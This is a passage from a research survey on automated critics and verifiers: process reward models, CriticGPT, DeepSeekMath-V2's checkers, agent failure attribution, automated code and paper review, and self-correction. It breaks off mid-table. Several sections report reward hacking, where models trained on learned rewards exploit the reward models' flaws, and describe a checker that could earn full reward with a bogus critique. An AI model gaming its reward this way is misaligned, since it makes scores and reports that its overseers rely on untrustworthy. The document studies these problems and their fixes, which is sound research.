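Multiplying Monte Carlo scores across steps counts the same risk several times, because each score already estimates the chance of eventual success. For reward models trained on Monte Carlo labels, the last step's score ranked solutions better than the product or the minimum of the step scores.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the continuations and the model judge placed the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data, and a critic trained on it was about as good as the one trained on all of the judge's labels. They built their final reward models with the same filter and no human step labels. The smaller model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and the larger one 78.3. The model trained on PRM800K, which started from the same base model as the smaller one, scored 56.5.

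Filtering by agreement worked well here because the two methods fail for different reasons. A sampler may repair an error or fail after a correct step, while a judge may overlook the error. Several language models asked for the same kind of verdict are more likely to share mistakes, and the errors of frontier judges did overlap.

Researchers have since tried other automatic sources of labels. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic checking to build faulty chains of reasoning in which the position of the first error is known. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) uses the model's confidence in those choices as the label. But in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a reward model trained on pseudo-labels scored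 very low on ProcessBench, and the smaller of the models by Zhang and colleagues remained the strongest overall.

### Critics that reason before they judge

A process reward model outputs only a number for each step, but a critic can write out its reasoning before giving a judgement. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) noticed that ordinary models mostly repeat the calculation they are supposed to check, and so repeat its mistakes. To train a better critic, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct criticise a step, then either check the step by another method or look for flaws in the first critique, and finally merge the two critiques. They kept only solutions on which every final judgement matched the human labels in PRM800K, which left about 4,500 examples.

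Fine-tuning on these examples raised the average F1 of a 7-billion-parameter model from 34.1 to 54.1 across six sets of solutions, four of them from ProcessBench. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for correctly identifying the first wrong step. This raised the score to 67.1 with 40,700 human-labelled solutions and to 63.5 with 14,200 solutions labelled by Monte Carlo estimation, compared with 58.2 for GPT-4o.

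The difference between human and automatic labels is much smaller here than in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, even though there were almost three times as many human labels. This may be partly because the rule for the Monte Carlo labels was stricter. In a solution with a wrong answer, a step counted as the first error only if every continuation from it and from all later steps failed, while more than half the continuations from each earlier step succeeded. In the ticket example, the wrong sum would therefore not count as the first error, and if no other step met the rule, Yang and colleagues would discard the solution. The critic trained on automatic labels had also learned from examples filtered using human labels, so this result doesn't show that human labels are unnecessary.

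### Open-ended proofs

Most ProcessBench problems have a short final answer, and fairly weak models wrote the solutions. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent Olympiad-level problems, most of them open-ended. Mathematical experts spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps, with official solutions for reference. They marked a step wrong if it was false, insufficiently justified or based on an earlier error.

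The reward model that had reached 78.3 on ProcessBench scored 37.3 at finding the first error in these solutions. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. A critic that is right half the time on both faulty and correct solutions would score 50. The weaker critics failed because they approved nearly everything. In one solution, Gemini made a general claim about a polynomial but proved it for only one input. The annotators marked the step as wrong, but an open-weight critic accepted it.

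GPT-5 did best, scoring 69.7. Its score rose to 75.7 when it labelled every step and the researchers took the first one it had marked wrong. A solution is correct only if all its steps are, so the same labels can be used to judge whole solutions. GPT-5 scored 89.5 on this task. Since both scores use the same labels, the 14-point difference comes from having to locate the error. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the difference was 23 points.

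Critics did better when they reasoned more. The step-level score of the open-weight model gpt-oss-20B rose from 59.7 at low reasoning effort to 70.9 at high effort. A majority vote among up to 16 low-effort attempts made almost no difference. A vote among eight attempts raised DeepCritic's average from 67.1 to 70.5, so repeated attempts may help more when each one is careful.

Three rounds of review produced the Hard2Verify labels, and Pandit and colleagues don't compare the critics with an expert working alone. GPT-5's score therefore shows that it missed or misplaced many errors, but not how far behind people it was. The critics are from 2025, and stronger models have since appeared.

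### DeepSeek's return to learned checkers

DeepSeek trained R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, without process rewards. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers tried them early in the project and abandoned them for three reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The researchers also wrote that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning that the model being trained finds ways to score well without reasoning better. Retraining the reward model to keep up would complicate training.

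*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using reward models in a later stage of reinforcement learning that made the model more helpful and harmless. For reasoning, the team could reward right answers without a learned judge.

Later work partly supports their decision. *VeriGate* (2026) summarises evidence that process reward models help a learner identify which steps mattered, but that models trained directly on these scores learn to exploit the reward models' flaws. Pandit and colleagues note that process rewards have brought only limited gains over rewards for final answers.

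A proof has no final answer to compare with an answer key, so DeepSeek returned to a learned checker ten months after R1. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read a proof, list its faults and give it a score $s'$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. The checker's reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s$ is an expert's score. The checker scores the proof as a whole, so the reasoning doesn't have to be divided into steps, and the list of faults identifies specific problems.

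This reward has a loophole. Suppose a proof omits a case and an expert gives it 0.5. A checker that overlooks the omission, complains about a perfectly good line of algebra and also gives 0.5 earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the checker's reports and trained a second checker to predict the ratings. It assesses whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Its own score, $R_{\text{meta}}$, multiplies the first checker's reward:

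$$R=(1-|s'-s|)\cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

If the second checker gives the complaint about the algebra a 0, the first checker now gets no reward for it. (The full formula also includes a factor for following the required format.) The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first checker's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, these quality ratings came from the second checker, and the first checker had been trained to get high ratings from it.

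Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs automatically. They ran the first checker many times on each proof and had the second checker review every fault it reported. Suppose a single run has a 10% chance of catching a subtle error. If the runs are independent, 64 of them have a 99.9% chance of catching it at least once. But if each run on a correct proof has a 5% chance of producing a false alarm, 64 runs have a 96% chance of producing at least one. Without the second check, most correct proofs would then be labelled faulty.

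Shao and colleagues report that these automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, and the labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training. The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the experts who marked its proofs. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 of its own checks. For most of the others, it correctly identified what was wrong with its proof. Retraining, which had seemed a burden with R1, became a regular part of the method because each improvement in the proofs required a better checker.

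### What formal proof checkers settle

A formal proof checker such as Lean avoids the problem of unreliable judges. The author writes the theorem and proof in a programming language, and the checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. If a step fails, the checker reports where, so neither a human nor an automated critic needs to look for the first wrong step. *FormalProofBench* (2026) grades models this way on 200 graduate-level problems, and lets them run code and revise for up to 40 turns before submitting.

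The program cannot check whether the formal theorem is the one the author meant. If a problem concerns all real numbers and the translation covers only positive ones, a valid proof of the translation may leave the original problem unsolved. Someone still has to compare the two statements, which is usually much less work than checking the proof.

Translating an informal proof can also hide gaps in it. If a proof says that a function is "clearly" continuous but gives no argument, a capable translator may supply one, and the program will accept the result. This shows that the claim is true, but the original step was still insufficiently justified, and Hard2Verify's annotators would mark it wrong. If the translation fails, the informal step may be wrong, or the translator may not have found the right way to express it formally.

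Informal proofs therefore still need judges that can read ordinary mathematical prose. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) includes 245 problems from undergraduate courses and doctoral qualifying exams. It uses an automated checker trained on many expert annotations to grade the proofs, so the reliability of the results depends on that checker.

### The step where an agent went wrong

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web or running code. Its transcripts can run to more than a hundred steps, and some of its mistakes do no harm because it later corrects them. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success if the later actions were adjusted to match.

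Suppose an agent has to find a museum's opening hours. In step 4 it opens the wrong museum's page, in step 6 it notices and goes back, and in step 9 it reads last year's timetable. The first wrong step is step 4, but the decisive error is in step 9. A Monte Carlo label similarly discounts an error that can be repaired later. This is a defect if the label is meant to show whether a step of mathematics is correct, but it is useful for finding out why a task failed.

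The Who&When dataset contains 184 annotated failures of multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion. Zhang, Yin and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the agent and the step at fault in three ways: reading the whole transcript at once, reading step by step until it found a mistake, and repeatedly halving the transcript and choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The table averages the results over two types of system, and over runs with and without the correct answer to the task.

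| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole transcript | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole transcript was the best method for identifying the agent but was worse than chance for identifying the step. Short transcripts of at most ten steps, where a random choice was right 19% of the time, raised the overall accuracy for steps. In the longest transcripts, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had a step accuracy close to 0%.

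*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier than naming the step, because an agent may act many times and a method that picks any of its steps still gets the agent right. Naming the agent can still be useful. Across all the failures of one system, every method correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. An approximate location may also be enough for a developer who will read the transcript anyway. In that system's transcripts, the method that read the whole transcript at once came within five steps of the decisive error 43.1% of the time.

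Models newer than GPT-4o have also struggled to locate errors in long tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested six, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none was the best in every domain. On software engineering tasks, the two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.5-397B, named the exact step in only 17.9% and 19.1% of cases, and the proprietary models had similar difficulty. Deciding whether a transcript contained an error was easier, with F1 scores of about 70% for software engineering and 88% for tasks in a computer terminal.

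The labels may be part of the difficulty. Zhang, Yin and colleagues' annotators had to imagine what would have happened after a correction, and they decided the final labels jointly, so there is no independent human score to compare with the 14.2%. Annotators for the *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) dataset saw suggestions from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 before deciding. The suggestions help with long transcripts, which average 120 steps in one of the dataset's two parts, but they could also make the human labels more like the models' answers.

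Planting the error avoids this problem because the cause is known without anyone having to judge it. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one mistake into a successful run and kept only if the task then failed. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer, so a critic that names a different step from the label is not always wrong. Planted mistakes also may not resemble those that agents make on their own.

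## Writing a critique that says what is wrong

A critique states in words what the mistake was, not just where it happened (at step 9 of an agent's run, for example), so that a person can check it and a model can act on it. In 2022, models wrote clearly worse critiques than people. By 2024, an automated critic found more planted bugs in short programs than paid contractors did, and in 2026 scientists rated one model's criticisms of research papers above those of each paper's best human reviewer. In both later comparisons, the models also made more false claims than the people did.

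### Detecting a fault and stating it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) compared models' abilities to produce an answer, tell good answers from bad ones, and state what is wrong with an answer. They had each model summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, judge whether summaries had any flaw, and write critiques of the flawed ones. For a summary that placed a story in a medieval kingdom, one critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game.

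The researchers compared the model's abilities to produce, judge and criticise answers on one scale by measuring how much each helped in choosing between two of its answers. To measure production, they took the first answer without any selection. To measure judgment, they took the answer the model rated less likely to be flawed. To measure criticism, they had the model critique each answer and people decide whether each critique was valid and how serious the fault was, then took the answer with the less serious fault.

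One of their measures is how often people prefer the selected answer to the first one, counting half a win when the two are the same. If a method picks the better of two answers with probability $a$, and there are no ties in quality, its win rate is

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot a=0.25+0.5a$$

Random selection has a win rate of 0.5, and perfect selection has a win rate of 0.75. If verdicts pick the better answer 80% of the time and critiques pick it 70% of the time, their win rates are 0.65 and 0.60, a gap of 0.05.

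On summaries, selecting answers by the models' verdicts gave better results than selecting them by critiques, and the gap stayed about the same as models got larger. Verdicts also did better on a logic puzzle, but critiques did better on addition and on multiple-choice questions about a text. For summaries, therefore, the models had some information about quality that they didn't include in their critiques. This is more striking because the method favours critiques. A model can make a complaint it has little confidence in, and a person will reject the complaint if it is wrong.

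A model may detect that an answer is bad without being able to say what is wrong with it, because its verdict can rest on clues that aren't faults. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model could recognise a labeller's writing style and guess that a summary is flawed because that labeller's summaries often are. The guess improves the verdict but doesn't identify a fault that the model could describe in a critique.

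The reverse also happens. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to predict whether someone had planted a bug in a program. In the 10% of cases where their largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics that wrote comments on the code still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time.

### Why critiques are hard to grade

A rater can check the claims in a critique much more easily than spot what it leaves out. Suppose a program has a serious bug on line 40, and a critique contains only valid complaints about two variable names and a missing comment. A rater has to find the bug independently to see that the critique failed, and finding it is the hard part of the job.

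Raters can also accept false complaints. When Saunders and colleagues showed labellers eight model-written critiques of each summary, the labellers reported about 50% more faults than without help. Some of the extra faults might have been invented, so the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and describe it. Other labellers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. The writers of the flawed summaries considered 71% of the assisted labellers' critiques valid, compared with 73% for unassisted labellers, so most of the gain was real.

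A known fault also makes raters more consistent. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed much more on whether a critique mentioned a specified bug than on whether it was comprehensive, petty or partly invented. Without a specified bug, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Critics trained only on programs without planted bugs did much worse, which the researchers attributed to these inconsistent ratings.

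### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT, the critic that McAleese and colleagues built, is a version of GPT-4 that reads a programming question with its answer and writes comments, each attached to quoted lines of code. Its training starts with the planted bugs:

1. Contractors edit programs that ChatGPT wrote so as to introduce a subtle bug, and describe the bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also try it on an existing critic, and aim for a bug that the critic misses in at least one of three attempts.
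2. A model writes several critiques of the altered program. The contractor compares three of them with the description from step 1. Each critique gets ratings from 1 to 7 on whether it mentions the planted bug, misses other serious problems, contains nitpicks or invents problems, and on its conciseness and overall quality.
3. The researchers train the critic by ordinary RLHF, with a reward model that predicts the contractors' overall rankings.
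4. When the critic is in use, a search generates many critiques of the same program and selects one.

In the researchers' illustration of step 1, a function should create several separate empty lists. The edited version creates one list and refers to it several times, so adding an item to one list adds it to all of them. A good critique explains this bug, while a poor one criticizes the function's name for not being descriptive.

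The search in step 4 forces the critic to start a comment by quoting some of the code. It samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and forces each to quote another passage. The first round produces four critiques and each of the next three produces eight, for a total of 28. The search then selects the critique with the highest value of

$$\text{score}=r+\lambda h$$

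where $r$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of quoted passages and $\lambda$ is a number that the developers choose. Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward of 2.0, and another has five comments and a reward of 1.4. With $\lambda=0.1$ the short critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9, and with $\lambda=0.3$ the long one wins by 2.9 to 2.6. Developers can therefore make the critic more or less thorough without retraining it. In most of the experiments, CriticGPT quoted four passages on average.

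### CriticGPT against paid contractors

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on natural errors, which were ChatGPT mistakes that a contractor had already noticed. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's in 63% of comparisons on natural errors and more than 80% on planted bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did.

The choice of natural errors should have helped the contractors, because a person had already spotted every one. Results on the planted bugs are harder to interpret, because contractors had chosen bugs that an automated critic tended to miss, which made the test harder for models, but CriticGPT had trained on bugs planted in the same way. It had also learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. A high score on planted bugs may therefore overstate how well a critic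 finds the errors that models make on their own.

The contractors were a reasonable baseline, though not the best possible one. They came from the group that supplied ChatGPT's training data, had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. They could run the code and look things up. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular programming libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The researchers have no doubt that some people could outperform the critic.

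The programs were also short, and none involved several files. The researchers didn't test bugs spread over many lines, which may be hard to locate or explain. CriticGPT's format, a comment on a quoted passage, suits faults that are in one place. If a program fails because two distant functions are based on different assumptions about the same data, each may look correct when quoted alone.

In one test, contractors saw a correct and an incorrect solution to the same competition problem and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. A critique from an early GPT-4-sized critic did not significantly change their accuracy. The researchers suspect the comparison was unequal, because they had sampled many solutions to get a correct one but only one critique per solution.

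The critic did better at finding mistakes in OpenAI's own data. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". Whenever it flagged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these reviews, they confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When another contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, the rating was that low only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and reading the critique may have influenced the reviewers. But a developer looking for bad labels would find more by starting with the answers the critic flags.

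### More faults found, more false alarms

A critic that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug and more likely to report one that isn't there. Contractors working alone produced the fewest nitpicks and false alarms, and ChatGPT without special training produced the most. CriticGPT produced fewer than ChatGPT but still far more than the contractors.

McAleese and colleagues also tested teams, in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. Contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer false alarms, though still more than critiques by contractors working alone. CriticGPT alone did not match this combination of thoroughness and accuracy at any setting of its search. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided contractors in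 60% of comparisons, about the same as the 63% for CriticGPT alone.

The best balance depends on what the critique is for. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a later OpenAI code reviewer and give a formula for the value of showing a comment to a programmer:

$$P(\text{correct})\,C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{verification}}-P(\text{incorrect})\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

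The first term is the benefit of catching a real fault, weighted by the probability that the comment is right. The other terms are the effort of checking the comment and the further harm from a false alarm, such as lost trust.

Suppose that catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves an expected $30-5-5=20$ minutes. At 20%, the expected saving is $12-5-8=-1$ minute, so the reviewer should leave the comment out. If catching the bug would save ten hours, even a 5% chance is worth reporting. A correct comment about a typo that saves two minutes has a net value of −3 minutes, because checking the comment takes longer than the time it saves.

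OpenAI designed the deployed reviewer to favor precision over recall, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from the checkers they use in training, because there they want to catch as many mistakes as possible. A critic tuned for one of these purposes may do badly at the other.

### Automated code review since CriticGPT

Trębacz and colleagues say that CriticGPT wasn't suitable for practical use. Its successor can read the whole code repository and run programs, whereas most earlier automated reviewers were given only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. When they gave GPT-5 this access, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved it further. Access to the repository partly addresses the problem of faults that involve several files,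 since the reviewer can follow a function to the places that use it.

Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. OpenAI built the tool and reported this figure itself, with no human figure for comparison. Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on problems that people had already confirmed, but they note that this test can't show whether any new problems the reviewer reports are real.

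*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, by Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), compares automated reviewers with people. It covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Some comments suggest replacement code that the programmer can accept directly. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if a later change to the same line was closer to the suggested code than to the original and became part of the finished program.

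| | People | Automated reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions made | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Suggestions adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Suggestions about defects, adopted | 53.7% | 16.7% |
| Reviews of human-written code that led directly to a related change | 47.6% | 24.5% |

These percentages imply that programmers adopted about 14,500 suggestions from people and 14,600 from automated reviewers. But programmers had to deal with more than three times as many suggestions from the automated reviewers.

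A suggestion can fail even when the critique behind it is right. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 automated suggestions that programmers had replied to but not adopted. In 28.7% of these cases the suggested code was incorrect. In another 24.0% the programmer fixed the problem in a different way, which implies that the reviewer had found something real. This is probably one reason why the gap is smaller in the last row of the table, where any related change counts. (Judging a critique by the correction it produces has its own difficulties.)

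Programmers also risk more by ignoring a human reviewer than by ignoring a program, because the human often has a say in whether the project accepts the change. Some of the "human" comments may also have come from people using AI, which the researchers could not detect.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures for automated reviewers. In its dataset of 54,791 automated comments on Python projects, programmers marked 72.9% of the comments from GitHub's Copilot as resolved, 67.2% of those from Cursor and 54.8% of those from OpenAI's Codex. But "resolved" only means that someone closed the discussion, which a programmer can do without changing any code. Programmers also sometimes act on a comment and leave the discussion open, as they had in 114 of 470 sampled open discussions.

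In the same sample, programmers rejected 67 comments as wrong and 112 because the code was intentional. One automated reviewer objected that an alert took too long to disappear, and the programmer replied that this was the desired behaviour. The code alone often doesn't show what is intended, but an automated reviewer could ask. In the data of Zhong and colleagues, 31% of human comments on human-written code mainly sought to understand it, for example by asking why the author had removed something. Automated reviewers rarely asked questions, and 88% of their comments on such code pointed out a weakness and proposed a fix without asking anything, compared with 31% of people's comments. When the code is intentional, the programmer can answer a question with a short reply, and the reviewer avoids the false alarm that a confident objection would raise.

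The share of comments that programmers act on is therefore only a rough guide to how many are correct. A programmer may ignore a true comment because it is trivial, or accept a false one without checking. Neither study had experts judge human and automated comments by the same standard.

### What human and automated reviewers notice in research papers

Scientists have made such a comparison for reviews of research papers. In an earlier evaluation, *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, Li, Qin and Liu Sheng (2025) tested Google's Gemini Pro on 246 articles about information systems and found its comments consistent but hardly insightful.

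In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from three models that could also read the supplementary files and code. The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the significance of the correct ones, and judged whether those that were at least marginally significant came with enough evidence.

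GPT-5.2 reached 60.0% on a score combining all three measures, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro were not statistically different from that reviewer's. All three models, none of which is current, beat the lowest-rated human on every measure. They made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

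The format probably helped the models. Kim and colleagues told the models to make at most five criticisms, and the models averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8. A reviewer limited to five points will tend to leave out the minor ones, which raises the average quality. Human reviewers also list small corrections to help the author, and the scientists would rate these as less significant.

The quality of individual criticisms doesn't show how much a review covers, so the researchers also checked how often reviewers raised the same points. One model raised 27.1% of the points in a given human review, and a second human raised 25.8%. About a quarter of the models' criticisms had no human counterpart. But on a different measure of overlap, two models shared 21.0% of their points, while two people shared 3.1%. Adding a second automated reviewer therefore brings in fewer new points than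 adding a second person, much as adding judges with overlapping errors does little to improve a majority vote.

The scientists' comments also pointed to 16 recurring weaknesses in the models' reviews that the human reviews didn't share. Three account for most of the incorrect criticisms: the models didn't know the methods that are standard in a subfield, lost track of material spread over long papers and several files, and treated minor issues as serious. An editor from another field may not recognise that a complaint about a standard method is wrong, though someone from the same field can easily dismiss it.

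*Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, September 2026) is a much larger comparison of human and automated reviews, covering 11,560 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. Gemma3-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, wrote one review of each paper. Its reviews listed about 13 weaknesses on average, and human reviews about 7. The researchers classified the weaknesses and questions by type. On 600 of the papers, they also tried a second prompt that told the model to concentrate on what expert reviewers care about. The table shows the results for those 600 papers.

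| | People | Model | Model with expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses concerning ideas, contribution or limitations | 45% | 38% | 41% |
| How fully a weakness is argued (1 to 5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| How far a question connects different parts of the paper (1 to 5) | 2.80 | 3.17 | 3.59 |
| Questions that point to a specific improvement | 44% | 37% | 31% |

People questioned whether the paper's ideas and contribution mattered, and told the authors what to improve, more often than the model did. The model's critiques focused more on procedures, gave more explicit reasons, and contained more questions about how methods, assumptions and evidence fit together. With the expert prompt, its critiques looked much more thoroughly argued, but they criticised almost the same things and gave less guidance on revision.

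This study classifies criticisms without checking whether they are correct, so the better-argued ones may still be wrong. Gemma also classified the criticisms, and its labels agreed only moderately with human labels (kappas from 0.31 to 0.58). Qwen3-32B's labels agreed better (0.62 to 0.79), and most of the differences between people and models remained when Yang and colleagues used those labels instead. Both models are much weaker than those that Kim and colleagues tested, so the differences may not be the same size for stronger models.

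The model's weakness in judging what matters also appears in a trial with real users. Kim and colleagues report that the AAAI-26 conference provided automated reviews for all 22,977 papers submitted to its main track. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of authors, reviewers and organisers, who preferred the automated reviews to human ones for technical accuracy and research suggestions. But they complained that the automated reviews misread some equations and tables, were too long, and had trouble separating important problems from minor ones.

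## Proposing the correction

A critic that proposes a correction has to identify what is wrong and supply better text. Four of the six systems in the WMT25 correction task lowered the translations' scores, even though an automated critic had already marked the faulty words for them. Models from 2023 were also poor at correcting their own reasoning. Reasoning models are much better at it, but in a September 2026 experiment, models still fixed many more faults when they had a user's feedback.

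### Finding the fault and fixing it

The chance that a critic corrects a fault is the chance that it finds the fault times the chance that it fixes the fault once found:

$$P(\text{corrected})=P(\text{found})\times P(\text{fixed}\mid\text{found})$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. A critic finds the fault in half of the wrong answers and fixes 80% of those, so it corrects $0.5\times0.8=40\%$ of the wrong answers, or 16. It would correct 20 if it fixed every fault it found, and 32 if it found every fault but still fixed only 80% of them.

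A critic can also change right answers to wrong ones. If this one wrongly flags 10% of the 60 right answers and replaces each with a wrong one, 6 right answers are lost. The number of right answers then rises from 60 to 70 instead of 76.

The formula leaves out cases where a model reaches the right answer by solving the problem again without finding the mistake. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested this with older models on school mathematics. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong answers as wrong, but corrected 29% when asked to check and correct them. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% and corrected 27%, so a model's correction rate is a poor guide to how many mistakes it finds.

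### The revision loop in Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers:

1. The model receives a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. It recommends an app for the purpose.
2. A written instruction asks the model to identify what is harmful in its answer. The model writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
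3. Another instruction asks for a version without the harmful content, and the model now advises against the hacking.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 until there are four revisions. Each round uses one of 16 principles, chosen at random, that tell the model what to look for.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the revisions, together with helpful answers to ordinary prompts.

Reward models trained on human preferences scored the answers as more harmless but less helpful with each revision. The first revision removed most of the harmful content. But the researchers found that many of their largest model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated. Asking for a revision without a critique made small models' revisions more harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

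A revision can succeed after a bad critique because the instruction in step 3 already specifies the kind of fault to remove. In the wifi example, the model also replaces the whole answer, so it doesn't have to identify exactly which words were harmful. An instruction to remove any mistakes from a calculation helps much less, because the model still has to find the mistakes.

### Correcting reasoning in 2023

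Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. The table gives the share of correct answers on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions). For the last row, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

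| | GPT-3.5, GSM8K | GPT-4, GSM8K | GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | GPT-4, CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.9% | 95.5% | 75.8% | 82.0% |
| After two reviews | 74.7% | 89.0% | 41.8% | 80.0% |
| Reviews with the answer key | 84.3% | 97.5% | 89.7% | 85.5% |

Without the answer key, the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Some earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues showed that those gains depended on the key. Using the key prevents the model from changing any right answer, and on a multiple-choice question it also shows that one option is wrong.

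"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" found two other reasons why self-correction had looked better than it was. First, it uses several attempts, which can raise accuracy even without correction. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated a problem and produced nine responses between them, they reached 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Second, some experiments gave the model fuller instructions for the revision than for the first answer. In a writing task with required words, putting the full instructions in the first prompt raised the score to 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1%.

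Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, measured separately how well models find errors and how well they fix them. They collected 2,186 chains of reasoning by Google's PaLM 2 on simple tasks such as sorting words. People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly on the first wrong step in the four tasks they labelled. GPT-4, the best model tested, identified the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of chains.

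PaLM 2 then received the location of the first mistake in each of its reasoning chains. It rewrote that step until the step was different, then continued from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Restarting from a random step corrected between 5% and 22%.

Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes was the main bottleneck. Their results also show a weakness in fixing them, because most of PaLM 2's wrong answers stayed wrong even when it was given the mistake's correct location. PaLM 2 might have fixed more if it had also been told what the mistake was.

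In a task about tracking objects that people swap, the method corrected 44% of the wrong answers but also made 7% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, a model that starts at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%. A critic therefore needs to raise fewer false alarms when the writer is more accurate.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) repeated the mistake-finding test with several of these models, including OpenAI's o3 from 2025. They compared o3's results with GPT-4's results from a prompt that showed it the whole chain at once. In Tyen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 had done better when it checked each step separately, so the table also includes GPT-4's best result on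 each task.

| Task | GPT-4, whole chain | GPT-4, best prompt | o3 |
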